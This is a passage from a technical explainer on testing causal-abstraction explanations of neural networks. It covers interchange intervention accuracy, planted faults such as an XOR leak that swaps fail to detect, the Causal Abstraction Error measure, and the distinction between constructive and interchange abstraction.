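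Swapping d would expose the mistake, since nothing depends on it. It therefore helps to test every variable, not only those close to the output. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares three versions of GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification. Swapping the heads that copy the correct name to the output gave scores of 99.5%, 98.5% and 99.5%. The scores differed more when the researchers swapped the earlier heads that feed into those heads.

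Some errors in a causal model go undetected even if we swap every variable. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, includes a system that computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. The wrong causal model computes m = 3x and then z = (2/3)m + 3. If we copy m from a source with x = 5, m is 10 in the system and 15 in the model, but z is 13 in both. The outputs match for every pair of base and source inputs, so IIA is 100%.

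How serious this is depends on whether we fixed the meaning of m in advance. If we multiply the system's m by 1.5 before comparing, the "wrong" model is exactly right. IIA doesn't require this conversion, so it cannot distinguish a wrong variable from a right one on a different scale. DAS has the same limitation. Sutter and colleagues note that it mostly ignores how network states translate into the causal model's values, except at the output.

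### Changing the parts that should not matter

An alignment also implies that the unmapped parts of the network do not affect the output. An ordinary invariance pair does not test this, because it changes only the part that carries X. Testing it would require changing the unmapped parts, leaving the part that carries X alone, and checking that the output stays the same.

This requirement follows from Beckers and Halpern's strict definition. Under their rule for translating interventions, setting only unmapped variables corresponds to doing nothing in the causal model, so the network's result, translated into the causal model's terms, must not change.

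Our alignment for the XOR-first network fails this test because we left out the unit c. On the input (1, 0, 1) the output is 1, but if we set c to 0, the output becomes ReLU(1 + 0 + 0 − 1) = 0. The algorithm is still a good description, since c carries r, which the algorithm needs. We can repair the alignment by adding a variable that copies r and matching it with c.

In deeper networks, some unmapped parts should affect the output. If X is at layer 4, later vectors have to carry X or its effects to the output, so overwriting them would break even a correctly described network. Méloux and colleagues label such parts "internal" and exempt them from the test. This is easy when the circuit's wiring is known, but in a trained network, a researcher who exempts too much may leave out parts that need testing.

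*InterpBench* (2024), which presents a collection of transformers trained to have known internal structures, shows why the test is necessary. The paper points out that interchange intervention training can leave unaligned parts doing calculations that affect the output, even when the aligned parts behave correctly. It therefore adds a "strictness loss", which penalizes the network when intervening on an unaligned part changes the output.

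### Ten systems and six planted faults

In July 2026, Méloux and colleagues tested over thirty ways of scoring an explanation on ten simulated systems with known explanations. These included a gas, predators and prey, a gene network, electronic circuits and the MOS 6502 processor. Only one, a compiled transformer, was a neural network. They also made wrong versions of each explanation or system to test which scores distinguished correct explanations from incorrect ones.

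They then built six smaller tests, each with a subtle fault. A score counted as detecting a fault if it differed significantly between the correct and faulty versions over 100 runs. The table compares IIA with their own measure, Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), both with and without CAE's test of unmapped parts.

| Fault | What is wrong | IIA | CAE without unmapped parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
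| Hidden confounder | An unmapped resource also affects the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| XOR leak | Two unmapped variables can switch the output on | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Wrong intermediate | m is 2x in the system and 3x in the causal model | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Spurious mediator | The causal model sends x's effect through m, but m has no effect | Detected | Detected | Detected |
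| Unreachable state | The causal model is wrong about a value of M that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Wrong direction | m affects y in the system but not in the causal model | Missed | Detected | Detected |

None of the scores based on ordinary behaviour, sensitivity to inputs or information content consistently detected the faults. We would expect this, because each faulty version matches the correct one until someone intervenes in the right place.

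In the XOR leak, the causal model is a chain in which X sets M and M sets the output Y. The system also has two unmapped variables, a and b, and computes

y = m OR (a XOR b)

On ordinary inputs a and b are equal, so a XOR b is 0 and y is simply m. The leak appears only if we change a and b separately:

| m | a | b | System's output | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
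| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping m never reveals the leak, because a and b keep their base values. Copying a and b together from another input doesn't reveal it either, since they are equal there too. Causal scrubbing would therefore miss the leak, because it takes all the unimportant parts that feed into the same place from a single input.

The last row shows that the leak has no visible effect when m is 1, because that alone makes the output 1. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes this as a general weakness of counterfactual tests, which can miss a cause when several causes are each sufficient for the effect. Varying m as well helps here. If we draw m, a and b independently at random, the leak shows up in a quarter of tests, and 11 tests give a 95% chance of seeing it.

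The unreachable-state test has a variable M with four possible values, 0 to 3, but the inputs produce only 0 and 2. The correct causal model outputs 1 when M is at least 2, while the wrong model puts the threshold at 1. The two models therefore disagree only at M = 1, where the system outputs 0.

An interchange intervention can copy only 0 or 2 into M, so by definition IIA should miss this fault. It should detect the wrong direction, because copying m changes the system's output when the causal model predicts no change. In the published results, IIA detected the unreachable state and missed the wrong direction. Random noise in the variables or details of the implementation may explain this. The count of two out of six agrees with the definition, but the result for the unreachable state is no reason to think that IIA normally covers such values.

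### Causal Abstraction Error

CAE measures how far apart the two routes in the definition of causal abstraction end up, averaged over interventions:

CAE = E_i [ D( τ(Run(N, i)), Run(H, ω(i)) ) ]

As before, N is the network or other system, H is the causal model, τ translates states and ω translates interventions. D measures the difference between two results, for example by squared error, and E is the average over interventions i. The researcher chooses which variables to compare and can include intermediate ones. A correct causal model has an error of 0, so lower is better, unlike with IIA.

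One version of CAE starts from the causal model:

1. Choose at random how many variables to set, and then which ones.
2. Draw a value for each from its full range, whether or not any input produces that value.
3. Pick a state of the system that translates to those values, and write it in.
4. In some tests, also overwrite the unmapped parts with random values. Continuous variables get Gaussian noise, integers shift by −1, 0 or 1, and true-or-false variables get a new random value.
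5. Run both and measure the difference.

The causal model has no counterpart to step 4, so any effect of the unmapped parts adds to the error. The other version draws values for the system directly and translates them into values for the causal model. In both versions, setting several variables at once can reveal interactions that don't show up in single swaps.

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a wrong explanation from a right one, although rare errors take more to detect. CAE also measures how badly an explanation fails. In the gas simulation, the ideal gas law had an error of about 0.02 when the gas was thin. The error rose steadily as the gas became denser and was close to 1 at densities above 0.45, where the law no longer holds.

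There is less evidence for the test of unmapped parts. Nearly all of the ten systems have no unmapped parts to disturb, except those declared internal. The paper gives the gene network and the logic circuit as exceptions, but elsewhere describes the logic circuit as having no unmapped parts. The evidence therefore comes mostly from the hidden confounder and the XOR leak, which the researchers built to require the test. These examples show that leaving out the test can hide an error, but not how often this happens in trained networks.

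CAE can also raise false alarms by giving a correct causal model a higher error. In the unreachable-state test, noise in the unmapped variables sometimes pushed the system into the region of the unreachable states, which raised the correct model's error and made that model harder to distinguish from the wrong one. In the gene network, the version that draws system values directly often produced values near a threshold. Adding noise to the system made these values easy to misclassify, which raised the correct explanation's error.

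This problem would probably be worse in a language model, where Gaussian noise in thousands of activations can easily produce states outside the usual range. A less disruptive test would copy each unmapped part from a different input, so that each part still holds a value the network produces. This test would detect the XOR leak as long as a and b both vary between inputs.

CAE does not solve the problem of flexible alignment maps either, because it scores the alignment that the researcher supplies. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a complex enough map could pass.

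### Constructive and interchange abstraction

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, a 2026 paper by Robin Lorenz and Sean Tull, gives separate names to what the theory asks for and what swaps can test. For a single variable X at location L, both definitions use the same equation:

τ(N_{L←v}(b)) = H_{X←τ(v)}(b)

Constructive abstraction requires this to hold for every input b and every value v that L could hold, while interchange abstraction requires it only for values that L takes on some input. If there are several variables, each can take its value from a different input. Constructive abstraction also requires comparing all non-input variables, which the definition of interchange abstraction does not require.

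The XOR-first network passes all 64 swaps, so the XOR-first algorithm is an interchange abstraction of it when only outputs are compared. But the algorithm is not a constructive abstraction of the network if a and b may take any value. If we set both to 1 on an input with r = 0, the network outputs 1. The causal model outputs 0 whenever r is 0, whether we translate (1, 1) as X = 0 or X = 1.

Geiger and colleagues' proof that passing every swap gives a constructive abstraction relies on a map that covers only the values that inputs produce. The disagreement is therefore about which values the map should cover. Sutter and colleagues call the narrower set "input-restricted" interventions and say researchers typically use these. Their set is slightly wider than ordinary swaps, since a value may also come from a run that was already edited in the same way.

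### A variable that merely goes along with the cause

The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* argues that even a perfect match can give the wrong account of a mechanism. Its example is a system with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The system copies x₁ to x₃ and then x₃ to the output x₅, while x₂ has no effect on the output. The only inputs considered are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

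The causal model is a chain of three variables, Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃, in which each copies the one before. We align Y₂ with x₃ and Y₃ with x₅, which is correct, but we align Y₁ with x₂. The match is still perfect:

| Test | System's x₂, x₃, x₅ | Causal model's Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Input (0, 0), no edit | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Input (1, 1), no edit | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Input (0, 0), middle variable set to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
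| Input (1, 1), middle variable set to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| New input (1, 0), no edit | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The causal model wrongly makes x₂ the cause. Comparing intermediate variables doesn't reveal this error, since the first four rows agree on all of them. The error appears only on an input outside the original set.

One commenter pointed out that this can happen to any causal model. For any model that fits on some set of inputs, we can invent a system that matches the model on that set but differs from it on one new input. The post's author agreed and said that researchers should think more about which assumptions would rule out such cases. But the author's main objection was that the causal model misdescribes the mechanism even on (0, 0) and (1, 1), where all its predictions are right.

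Another reply was that an explanation can be acceptable even if it holds only for a narrow range of inputs, as long as its conditions are stated. This explanation would need the condition "x₁ = x₂". The author accepted that the condition would make the predictions correct but denied that it would make the explanation good.

The condition is still worth stating, so that people know not to use the causal model on (1, 0). The bucketing method of Li and colleagues can find such conditions, but it groups inputs by whether swaps pass, so it cannot find one that every available input already meets.

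The puzzle also arises only if we never intervene on the inputs. If x₁ and x₂ were activations inside a network, we could copy x₂ alone from (1, 1) into (0, 0). The causal model would predict an output of 1, the network would still give 0, and the sensitivity pair would fail. The puzzle therefore matters most for input features that always occur together in the data, such as the position and letter of an answer when the options are always labelled a to d.

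### Do values that no input produces matter?

Separating x₁ from x₂ requires the state (1, 0), which by assumption never occurs. Someone could object that such states are irrelevant to how the network works. For example, in the unreachable-state test, the wrong threshold never leads to a wrong prediction on an actual input. Beckers and Halpern also say that their strong definition, which covers every intervention on the causal model, is too demanding for some applications.

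The objection is persuasive for values that the network could never produce, but in practice researchers don't know which values those are, only which ones came up in their sample. A language model can receive any text, so a state that didn't occur on a few thousand prompts may occur on the next one.

The objection is also weaker for new combinations of familiar values. In the XOR leak, a = 1 and b = 0 might each be common. The causal model predicts that neither matters, alone or in combination. If an unusual prompt or further training later makes a and b differ, the prediction fails.

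Testing can sensibly start with values and combinations from real inputs, then combine values from different inputs, and only then use values that no known input produces. A failure at the first stage is evidence against the causal model or its alignment on ordinary inputs. If failures appear only at the last stage, they matter mainly to someone who plans to edit the network or use it on very different inputs.
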